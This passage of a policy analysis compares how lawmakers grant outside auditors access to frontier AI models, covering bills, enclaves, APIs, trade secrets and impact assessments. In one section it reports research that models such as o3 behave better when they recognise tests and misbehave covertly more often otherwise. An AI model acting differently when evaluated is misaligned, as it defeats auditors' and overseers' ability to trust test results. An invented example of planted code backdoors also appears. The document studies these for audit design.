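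For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed auditors and others who worked with New York City's Local Law 144. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective audit regime, and auditors described difficulty getting data. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

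A right of access would help with the auditors' complaint about data, but it wouldn't reach employers who decide that the law doesn't apply to them and never hire an auditor. The Illinois Act is less prone to this problem because computing power and revenue are easier to verify than a hiring tool's influence on a manager's decision.

### The clauses compared

| Rule | Who gets access | What they can reach | Who sets the security terms | Consequence of refusal |
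|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, section 10(d) | Auditor hired by the developer | Materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents | Developer | No separate penalty; up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the audit isn't done as required |
| FRONTIER Act bill, section 4(c) | Auditor hired by the developer | Materials, records, personnel and systems | Developer | Up to $1 million a day; court order |
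| FRONTIER Act bill, section 5(e) | Licensed IVO hired by the developer | The same, for assessments and ongoing monitoring | Developer, but terms must be "narrowly tailored" | Up to $1 million a day; court order |
| New York bill A11636 | Auditor hired by the developer; accredited from 2029 | Materials "reasonably necessary"; regulations set the level | State office sets rules to protect secrets | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
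| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody by right | Whatever the contract allows | The contract | No penalty; the auditor must report limitations |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Nobody by right | Data that the employer or vendor supplies | The contract | No penalty for refusing; an employer that uses the tool without an audit risks fines of up to $1,500 per violation |

None of these rules requires the developer to supply computing power, though OpenAI gave it free to the investigators of the Hugging Face breach. An IVO could argue that access to "systems" under the FRONTIER Act includes computing power, but the bill does not specify whether it does.

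### Private auditors or government reviewers

Supporters of licensed private auditors argue that developers shouldn't be the only judges of their own safety. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, and Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored it, present IVOs as an independent way to check whether safeguards work, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outside assessors can bring a wider range of expertise and methods than a company's own staff. Obernolte also emphasises predictability, describing the FRONTIER Act as a source of "clear rules of the road" for developers in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

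This model has the same weakness as the EU's notified bodies, because the auditor depends on the developer for its next contract. The FRONTIER Act would still give IVOs a reason to be thorough, because an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the bill would also shield IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which removes another reason to be thorough.

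BSA considers a state framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) premature. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which is more sympathetic to outside assessment, acknowledges that tests often fail to measure what assessors intend. Licensing IVOs can't fix this problem if the licensing official can't reliably tell good methods from bad ones.

The case for government review starts from public accountability. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, supports letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. It argues that companies should have flexibility because they hold much of the technical expertise, but that officials need independent evidence for future policy. The report also calls for a stronger network of outside assessors, so it treats government review and outside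 assessment as compatible.

The AI Kill Switch Act from Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after an incident. Companies that defy an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, so it might not apply to a case like the Hugging Face breach. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

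A government reviewer doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract and can have both access to a model and the power to stop its release. But it needs staff who can test frontier models, and developers compete to hire the same people. The FRONTIER Act divides the work between IVOs and the Secretary of Commerce. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model's development or use. The Secretary can also act without a referral, but would need another source of evidence about the model, because the July bill gives the department no general right to test models itself.

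## How access is given without exposing models and trade secrets

The FRONTIER Act bill would give an IVO access to a developer's "systems", and the EU regulation lists "model weights", but neither specifies how an auditor would access them. An auditor could study the same activations at the company's office, through an API, or on a copy of the model in another country. The risk that the model is leaked or stolen differs greatly among these options.

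One of the six main methods is a *hardware enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything it holds in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Another is a *cryptographic proof*, which lets a company show that a statement about its model is true without revealing the weights.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the auditor can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
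| On-site work on company machines | The auditor's staff, questions and tests | Notes and results that the company has cleared | Take files away or hide the tests from the company |
| Special API | Queries and requests for internal signals | Replies, word probabilities, activations or gradients | Copy the weights or run an operation that the API doesn't offer |
| Secure environment run by a third party | The company's model and the auditor's tests | Results that the operator has checked | Remove any other material |
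| Hardware enclave | Encrypted weights and encrypted tests | Results that both sides agreed to release | See the weights or run code that the company hasn't approved |
| Cryptographic proof | An agreed question and the company's secret weights | An answer and a proof that it is correct | Explore the model beyond the agreed question |
| Transfer of the weights | A copy of the model | Whatever the auditor chooses to measure | Only what the contract forbids |

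### Working on company machines

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) favors on-site work over the other methods but describes it as unfeasible as of March 2025, for legal and geopolitical reasons.

In 2026, OpenAI let the investigators of the Hugging Face breach work in its offices, and Anthropic gave METR staff nearly the same access as its own staff. Both companies invited American organisations, though Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, Faculty, is based in London.

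Foreign governments have had more trouble getting access. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body with access to assess it, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited three months for access to Mythos 5. EU officials also have no power to enter an office in San Francisco, so on-site work there depends on the company's consent.

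On-site work keeps the model weights on the company's premises, but Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. They suggest precautions that other industries already use, such as document rooms, escorts and accounts that expire automatically. Auditors also have a confidentiality problem, because the company can watch the tests they run on its machines.

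### A special API

An API can return much more than text. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when auditors can run any process on a model indirectly but can't copy its parameters. This access needs no new kind of hardware, since the model stays on the company's servers.

Internal signals can still reveal trade secrets. A language model calculates its scores for all possible next words by multiplying a list of internal numbers by a fixed table. If the model has 100,000 possible words and the list has 8,000 numbers, every set of scores is a combination of the same 8,000 patterns. Someone who collects the full scores for 10,000 different prompts can count the patterns and so learn the length of the list, which indicates the model's size. The company can reduce this risk by returning only the highest scores or by adding noise, but both make the auditor's measurements less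 precise.

A model's ordinary replies also carry a risk, because a competitor can train its own model to imitate them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this.

A special API does little to keep the auditor's tests private from the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that one proposed "flexible query API" requires the company to see and approve all the audit code.

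### A secure environment run by a third party

A neutral operator can hide the auditor's tests from the company and the company's model weights from the auditor, but both must trust the operator, and its computers become a target for theft. The operator must also check what leaves the testing environment. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) describes a design that combines enclaves, an interface that gives auditors analytical signals but no raw parameters, and limits on the data auditors can export.

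Export limits, which cap how much data can be taken out, work well against simple copying of a model. At one byte per parameter, a model with 744 billion parameters takes up 744 gigabytes, so a thief limited to one gigabyte a day would need about two years to copy it. The limits work less well against training another model to imitate the original, because that requires only a large enough set of the original's replies.

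The design proposal describes enclave hardware as ready for production, but says that developers still have to build and validate the auditing interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise reports a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

### How an enclave works

An enclave reduces the need to trust the operator. The process has four main steps:

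1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets others recognise its signature.
2. When the enclave starts, it calculates a *hash* of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the hash. This signed statement is called an *attestation*.
3. The company and the auditor each compare the hash with the one they expect. If it matches, they send in the weights and the tests through encrypted channels.
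4. Both approve the code. The enclave runs it, releases the agreed results and deletes the rest.

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. Each side first gave the other a fake version of its material so that researchers could write the test code without seeing the real model or data.

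With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The transfer, the run and the return of the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) says instead that the run took under two hours once the material was in place. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, but the evaluator could still see the model's architecture and Anthropic could still see the test code. The trial also used no secret material, so neither side risked much.

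### A test with real secrets

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the first such test in which both sides had something to protect. AVERI, a nonprofit research institute for AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts on harmful content. The evaluators did not see the weights, and Google did not see the prompts or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

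The protection had two gaps. First, AVERI could not have all of Google's code for running Gemini checked. OpenMined's method lets each side black out secret parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out. Google's code contained proprietary operations that would have taken too long to replace. Second, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the unchecked code and accepted the setup, but it still had to trust Google while testing Google's model.

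The pilot needed only one NVIDIA H100 chip, but the largest models run on many machines. Trask and colleagues say the next step is clusters of enclaves. Moving a model into an enclave may also take work because, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's own AI chips don't yet support enclaves.

Experts have to check enclaves before anyone can rely on them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in a system that Meta built to process private messages in enclaves. Eight of them could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy protections. Ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing a comparable Google system, and their review excluded the underlying enclave platform.

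### What encryption costs

The slowdown of less than 5 per cent cited in both OpenMined trials comes from earlier work, not from the trials. *OpenPcc* (2026) found that the software that checks and protects each request added a single-digit percentage to the processing time on a model with 8 billion parameters. This was on top of the time added by the encrypted hardware.

The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has run GLM-5.1, a model with 744 billion parameters, in an enclave on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. In 2025, Tlaie, who is part of the organisation, and Farrell had doubted that enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that encryption slowed ordinary use by 6.7 per cent, and that the slowdown was 33.4 per cent when auditing software also read the model's activations. Their post, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, appears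 on the website of Tinfoil, which sells enclave services and supplied the platform.

The difference comes from the way chips share work. The main processor normally records the instructions for producing a word once, and the AI chip then replays the recording. A replay skips the extra code that copies out activations, so the auditing software has to turn the recording off. The two chips then exchange many more messages, and the enclave encrypts each one. The post gives timings for a second model:

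| Way of running the model | Without encryption | With encryption | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording turned off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording turned off, activations copied | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The percentages understate the total slowdown, because each compares encrypted and unencrypted runs of the same kind. An encrypted run that copies activations takes nearly five times as long as an ordinary unencrypted run, mostly because the recording is turned off. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could turn it off only for the layers the auditor wants to read. The EU regulation allows an access decision to set a minimum speed, but until software can do this, a minimum that applied only to ordinary queries would help auditors little.

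GLM-5.1 is a public model, so the test is better evidence of speed than of companies' willingness to put secret weights in an enclave. Tinfoil (2026) found no public measurements for enclaves in NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips and published its own.

### Proofs and copies

In a zero-knowledge proof, the company first publishes a commitment *c = H(W, r)*, a hash of its weights *W* and a random number *r*. When the auditor sends a query *x*, the company returns an answer *y* and a proof that it knows values of *W* and *r* for which *c = H(W, r)* and *y = f(W, x)*, where *f* is the model's calculation. The auditor can check the proof without seeing *W*. The company can't switch models between queries without publishing a new commitment.

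The auditor learns that the answer is genuine, but not why the model gave it. The answers can still leak information. In the proposals that *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* discusses, the company also sees the whole audit. Charnock and colleagues say these tools probably have to become more efficient at large calculations before anyone can use them reliably at scale. A related technique, in which several parties compute a result together without sharing their data, can also be prohibitively slow, according to *Auditor in a box*.

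Transferring the weights to the auditor is technically the easiest method and gives the auditor the most freedom and privacy. But a company can't recall a copy once it has leaked. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone then published the full model, including the weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights so that it could keep its benchmark secret.

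### Is the tested model the one customers use?

A secure audit still misleads the public if the company sells a different model, much as Volkswagen's cars ran differently in emissions tests than on the road. An attestation shows only what ran in the enclave during the audit, so someone has to compare the audited model with the public product.

The most direct way to check that customers are using the tested model is to compare hashes. An auditor records the hash of the tested weights, then calculates the hash of the weights on the servers that handle customers' requests. The Commission can demand access to those servers under its regulation, but most private auditors can't. The hash also changes if the company compresses the weights to save money, even if the model behaves almost identically. A matching hash verifies only the weights, so the auditor has to check the system prompt and safety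 filters separately.

If the public product also runs in an enclave, customers can check that it uses the audited model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running audits in enclaves so that users can later make this check. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft already offers a service with a public attestation policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. Zero-knowledge proofs could serve the same purpose if the company attached one to each answer, but that would multiply the computation required.

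An auditor without any of this can compare the answers given through the audit channel with those given through an ordinary customer account. For example, the auditor sends 200 prompts ten times each through each channel and calculates how much the two sets of answers differ. The auditor then shuffles the answers to each prompt between the sets 1,000 times and recalculates the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than at least 950 of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

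Like any test based on queries, this one can reveal a substitution but can't rule one out. Outputs can also differ because of a different system prompt or filter, even when the weights are the same. The customer account has to be anonymous, or the company could route that account's queries to the audited model too.

### Trade secrets and confidentiality

Trade-secret law rarely prevents a regulator from getting access. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 leaves in place any law that requires companies to disclose information to public authorities. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of the same year does not prohibit lawful government activity. But officials must keep what they learn confidential. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act imposes this duty on everyone involved in applying the Act, and expressly protects source code. A US federal employee who discloses a trade secret without legal authority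 commits a crime.

Private auditors have no such general exemption, so they need a contract or a statute. In both the EU and the US, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company therefore has a legal reason to demand a confidentiality agreement even from an auditor it trusts. What else it can demand depends on the statute. Illinois lets the developer set the security terms, while the FRONTIER Act bill would require an IVO's terms to be narrowly tailored. Even when an auditor has signed a confidentiality agreement, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects them if they reveal a secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law.

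### Source code in trade agreements

Trade agreements can limit the access that a law may require. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, bars each government from demanding access to source code owned by a person or company from either of the other two countries as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in that code.

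The second paragraph makes an exception that allows a regulator or court to require a company to preserve source code and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Canada could therefore demand an American developer's code after a serious incident. It would find it harder to defend a law requiring every American developer to show its code to a private auditor before selling a model, because a private auditor is not obviously a "regulatory body" and a routine audit of every company is not obviously "specific".

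The clause doesn't apply to much of an audit. It doesn't mention queries, documents or training data, and model weights aren't source code in the usual sense because they are produced by training. The clause also doesn't protect American companies from American laws such as the Illinois Act.

Article 207 of the trade agreement between the EU and the UK contains a similar ban. It has exceptions for courts, competition authorities, and regulators acting under laws on the public safety of users online. An EU authority that wanted a British hiring tool's source code to check for bias might have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions instead.

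### The security argument and the reply

AI companies argue that every outsider with deep access gives spies and competitors another way in. Hurel and colleagues, whose Google-funded report for the British security think tank RUSI draws on 39 experts, warn that a thief can use an auditor's stolen password and that an account left open after the audit gives an attacker more time. They add that even limited access can help someone prepare a larger theft. But they admit that some of these threats are hypothetical and that their real-world examples don't necessarily come from audits.

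Companies also question whether auditors need deep access. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues quote and call unsubstantiated. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them, partly because a company's own staff know its systems better.

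Auditors reply that some models now recognise tests and behave better in them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. The experiment required the ability to edit the model's reasoning. Reading the reasoning is not always enough to tell whether a model suspects a test. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, the written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 0.8 per cent of cases, while the model's activations showed signs that it suspected one in 6.5 per cent.

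Apollo Research earns income from evaluations and so has an interest in deeper access, but its examples show tests that auditors can't run with queries alone. None of these tests requires the weights to leave the developer's systems. Security is therefore a much stronger reason to refuse auditors a copy of the model than to refuse them an API that returns activations. Hurel and colleagues also reject a blanket restriction and want protections that match the risk of each kind of access.

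Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to what the AI company used in its own tests, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. It suggests isolated environments for the most sensitive work but leaves the technical details to researchers. An enclave could also ease the EU's dispute over logs, since the Commission could hide its questions from the provider while the provider kept recording who connects. The American standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

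## Whether lawmakers compare technical options before they write access rules

Auditors can work on site, use special APIs or secure enclaves, or receive copies of the weights. These methods differ in what they let an auditor find, what they cost and how easily a model could leak. Lawmakers could compare them before writing an access requirement. The European Commission analysed the AI Act at length before proposing it, but its discussion of enforcement treated access as a single power. There is little sign that any legislature has compared methods of access since.

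### What a comparison would contain

A comparative assessment judges several options by the same criteria and explains the choice between them. For an access requirement, it needs five elements:

- an audit question narrow enough to have a right answer, such as whether a model hides its abilities during tests
- the access options, including the least intrusive one that might work
- common criteria: how many faults auditors detect, how many false alarms they raise, cost, time, and the risk of a leak
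- evidence for each option on each criterion, with the gaps marked
- a reasoned choice, which names the criterion that decided it and the finding that would change it

The assessment has to start with the question the audit is meant to answer, because a different question can reverse the result. Goyal and colleagues found that access to hidden layers barely improved estimates of a fairness gap but greatly improved lie detection. Their seven-step method could supply much of the evidence for the assessment.

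Detection rates mean little without false alarm rates, because an auditor who flags every model as faulty will catch every faulty model. Leak risk is the hardest criterion to measure, because companies rarely publish their security failures and nobody would run an experiment that might let thieves get a frontier model's weights. Assessors can use experts' estimates instead, as long as they label them as estimates and check whether the same option would still be best if the estimates were badly wrong.

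### An example with invented figures

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether AI models that write software contain a backdoor that makes them insert security flaws when a request includes a certain phrase. Researchers make 100 versions of a public model and plant such a backdoor in 50 of them (all figures in this example are invented). Three teams then examine all 100 versions, each with a different kind of access, and security experts estimate the leak risk.

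| | Chat queries | Special API that returns activations | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors found, out of 50 | 15 | 35 | 38 |
| Sound versions wrongly accused, out of 50 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of one audit | $60,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Working days | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of a leak per audit | Near zero | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |

The regulator audits 20 models a year and expects one of them to have a backdoor. Chat queries would give it a 30 per cent chance of finding that backdoor. The special API would raise the chance to 70 per cent and cost an extra $1.8 million a year, or $4.5 million for each additional backdoor found.

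Copies of the weights would raise the chance of finding a backdoor to 76 per cent for another $1 million a year, or almost $17 million per additional backdoor found. They would also create a chance of about one in ten each year that at least one model leaks. The difference between finding 35 and 38 backdoors could easily be luck.

The regulator therefore chooses the special API. This choice doesn't depend much on the experts' guess about the risk of leaks. Even if the true risk from copies were a hundred times lower than they guessed, copies would still be poor value unless finding a backdoor was worth more than $17 million.

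The table also shows that auditors using the API would wrongly flag about two of the 19 sound models every year, so nearly three-quarters of all alarms would be false. The regulator might have missed this problem without the table. The rule needs a second step, such as a more thorough check on the company's own servers, before the regulator acts on an alarm.

### What the Commission compared in 2021

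The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (April 2021), which accompanied the proposal for the AI Act, compares five options for the law as a whole and several narrower choices about enforcement.

| Question | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of law? | A voluntary label; separate laws for each sector; binding rules for high-risk AI; the same with voluntary codes for other AI; binding rules for all AI | Binding rules for high-risk AI, with voluntary codes for the rest |
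| When do authorities enforce it? | Before sale; after sale; both | Both |
| Who checks a system before sale? | The provider; an outside body; a mixture | A mixture |
| Which high-risk systems go into a public register? | All; none; only stand-alone systems that mainly affect fundamental rights | Only the stand-alone systems |
| Must users assess the effects on fundamental rights separately? | Yes; no | No |

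The Commission lists access among the powers of national authorities that check products already on sale. These authorities could inspect AI systems on site or remotely, and could request documents and other information, "including access to source code and relevant data". The discussion of enforcement doesn't cover whether an authority would learn more from source code than from queries, or what either would cost. The Commission discusses the register in more detail, explaining, for example, that a second entry would be wasteful for some medical devices because they already appear in another database.

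One likely reason for the difference is that the European Commission took the power from existing law, while the register was new and had to be justified. The Commission writes that the authorities would have all the powers in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which also covers toys and lifts.

If the drafters had compared source code with model weights, they might have mentioned both. Instead, they gave national authorities no express right to the weights.

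Negotiators also set the order of access in Article 74 of the Act after the assessment. The Commission's proposal had let authorities demand source code whenever they needed it to check compliance, but negotiators later made source code access the last stage.

### A chapter added during the negotiations

The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no rules for general-purpose AI. The French government, then chairing the Council, proposed adding general-purpose AI on 13 May 2022, according to BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*. France wanted to apply several of the high-risk requirements, such as those on risk management and accuracy, directly to these systems. BSA and other trade associations objected that this departed from the law's original purpose.

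A later draft by the Council of the EU (2022) was more cautious. The Commission would carry out a detailed impact assessment before deciding, in an implementing act, how the requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. The Commission would have to consider technical feasibility in particular. The Council kept this plan in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022. The employers' federation BusinessEurope also asked for an impact assessment, with full consultation of everyone affected.

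The planned assessment would have concerned companies' duties, and the Council didn't ask for a comparison of ways to inspect a model. But such a comparison would have fit naturally in an assessment of technical feasibility.

In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted its own rules for "foundation models", the models on which companies build other products. That December, negotiators replaced both these rules and the Council's earlier approach with a new chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 9 December, according to a Council timeline. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes whether to regulate these models as one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the negotiations. Article 92, which gives the Commission access to the models, requires an implementing act but no impact assessment.

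The EU's procedures didn't require a new assessment either. Under a 2016 agreement on law-making, the Parliament and the Council need to assess their own substantial amendments only when they consider it "appropriate and necessary". No impact assessment of the new chapter appears to exist. A missing assessment is weaker evidence that lawmakers didn't compare technical options than a published one that leaves out access, because negotiators may have compared options in papers they never released.

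### Six studies and a consultation

The Commission had research done after the Act passed. Between September 2024 and June 2025, its science service, the Joint Research Centre, coordinated a pool of experts who produced six studies on general-purpose models. The Centre released the studies in October 2025.

Five of the six studies deal mainly with which models the rules cover. They examine computing-power thresholds, how to categorise models, when a modified model counts as new, how to identify high-impact capabilities, and whether a model's reach should count towards systemic risk. The sixth, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025), recommends the most rigorous and costly safety tests only for models that pass a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk uses. This involves a trade-off between cost and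 depth, as a comparison of access methods would, but it concerns which models to test. None of the six is mainly about auditors' access.

The Commission then drafted the regulation on its access to models. The public could comment from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The recitals of the final text cite a favourable opinion from the committee of member states but mention no impact assessment.

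Under its guidelines, the Commission normally carries out an impact assessment when a measure is likely to have significant effects and there is a real choice of options. It could argue that this regulation makes no technical choice, because officials choose the form of access in each decision. That argument is fair for the list of access types but less convincing for the power to disable logs, since a controlled environment might protect the tests just as well.

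The consultation produced arguments on both sides but few measurements. CCIA Europe, a trade association, makes requests about APIs and logs in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It also warns that an expert who evaluates several competing companies could leak one company's secrets to another, or give them all the same advice and so the same weaknesses. These points are worth including in a comparison, but CCIA Europe doesn't estimate how many faults API tests would miss, how often experts leak secrets, or what a controlled environment would cost.

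### What American agencies must analyse

US federal agencies have to compare alternatives before they issue major regulations. Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993, applies to "significant" rules. If an agency expects a rule to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, it must assess the costs and benefits of the rule and of reasonable alternatives, and explain why it prefers the rule. A White House office reviews the analysis. The order also requires agencies to set performance objectives where feasible instead of dictating how companies must comply, so it favours functional rules over technology-specific ones.

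Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office, explains how to do the analysis. An agency should generally examine at least three options: the one it prefers, a stricter one and a milder one. For an access rule, these could be chat queries, a special API and copies of the weights. When an agency can't put a price on a benefit, it can calculate how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. The $4.5 million per backdoor in the invented example is such a figure. The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023, but in 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version.

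These rules apply to agencies but not to Congress, which can write any access clause it likes. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what many bills would cost the government and whether they would impose large costs on companies or states, but it doesn't compare technical alternatives. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the words "materials, records, personnel and systems" would become law without any such comparison. The executive order could apply to a later Department of Commerce regulation on licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), if its economic effects were large enough. The order would not apply to a decision to approve one IVO's audit plan, because that isn't a regulation.

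State agencies have similar duties under state law. In New York, an agency proposing a rule generally has to publish a statement of any significant alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. Bill A11636 would leave "the level of access" to regulations, so the responsible office would probably have to explain its choice. An access clause written directly into a statute, as in Illinois, doesn't go through that step.

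### Illinois and California

Illinois legislators rely largely on bill analyses that each party's staff write for their own members and seldom publish. There is no known public comparison of access methods for the state's audit law, but staff may have made one without publishing it. The law's only example of audit material is slight evidence that the drafters were thinking more about paperwork than about ways of testing a model.

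In California, legislative staff publish an analysis of a bill at each committee stage, usually covering current law, the bill's changes, the cost to the state, and the arguments for and against. SB 813 and AB 1405 give auditors no right of access, so staff had little reason to compare APIs with on-site work. They will have more reason if the state requires IVOs inside frontier companies, as Governor Newsom asked officials to consider in his executive order.

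### Virginia orders a study

Virginia decided to study independent verification organizations (IVOs) before writing rules for them. As introduced, HB 797 would have let these organizations apply for a licence from the state's information technology agency, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The enacted version instead directs a legislative commission on technology to evaluate whether such a framework is feasible. It passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026), which promotes the IVO model.

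Money seems to have been the main reason for the change. The bill's sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, said he turned the bill into a study because an executive order by Trump had put $1.48 billion of federal broadband funding at risk, according to Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026). Hayes added that the delay would let Virginia learn from other states.

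The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) lists six matters for the commission:

- the nature and size of the risks from AI used in Virginia
- whether there are measurable indicators of risk
- existing standards for reducing the risks
- current methods for judging whether those measures work
- how other states assess AI
- the cost of an IVO framework

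If the commission recommends a framework, it must also consider whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it. The list doesn't include methods of access. The fourth item could prompt the commission to discuss them, since an assessor can't judge a safety filter without some way to test it, but the commission could satisfy the law without doing so.

The budget also limits what the commission can learn. The Virginia General Assembly set aside $25,000 for the study, one-sixteenth of the value of the computing credits used to investigate the Hugging Face breach. That may pay for a review of existing research, but probably not for new experiments with auditors. A legislative research body also found "limited technology law expertise" in the office that drafts Virginia's bills, and suggested that outside lawyers might cost less than hiring specialists, according to Radio IQ's *Delegate*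 (2026).

The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. A Virginia General Assembly list of reports showed it as pending in August, and there was no sign of a published version in early December. Hayes, who chairs the commission, told Radio IQ in October that legislators had already decided to regulate AI in 2027. But he expected bills on chatbots, children's safety and privacy, so he may not have been prejudging the study of IVOs.

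The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Under Fathom's model, the state would set safety goals, and private independent verification organizations (IVOs) would develop the technical criteria. IVOs, rather than lawmakers, would then compare access methods. They know the techniques, but they also compete for the companies' business.

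### Acting first or comparing first

Lawmakers have good reasons to act before they have a full comparison. Without an access requirement, a company decides what outsiders see, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, and it keeps doing so while lawmakers wait for a long study. Findings also go out of date quickly. Results from the 2025 auditing game favoured deeper access, but a year later a black-box tool did best in *AuditBench*.

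Comparing the options may also require the access that the comparison is supposed to justify, because researchers can't test what deeper access reveals about a frontier model until they have it. If developers refuse to grant that access, lawmakers who insist on direct evidence before writing rules could wait indefinitely.

The argument for comparing technical options first is that a bad rule is hard to correct. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that respond too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. Once companies have built an interface to meet a legal requirement, they have a reason to defend it, even if auditors find it useless.

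Comparing technical options need not take years. About two years passed between the adoption of the AI Act and the Commission's regulation on access, and the Joint Research Centre's experts completed six studies in ten months of that time. EU law also required the European Banking Authority to analyse costs and benefits before it proposed standards for the interfaces that connect outside apps to bank accounts.

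Urgency gives lawmakers a strong reason to create a right of access quickly, but a much weaker reason to specify the technical means in the same text, because officials can choose those later. The EU's regulation creates the right and leaves the means to each decision.

Officials who choose the form of access case by case can compare the options only if they record the cost and findings of each form and sometimes try a cheaper one on the same question. The regulation doesn't require them to discuss the alternatives or publish the results. The Commission could therefore run ten evaluations with access to model weights without anyone learning whether API access would have been enough.

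## Earlier laws that required companies to build a technical interface

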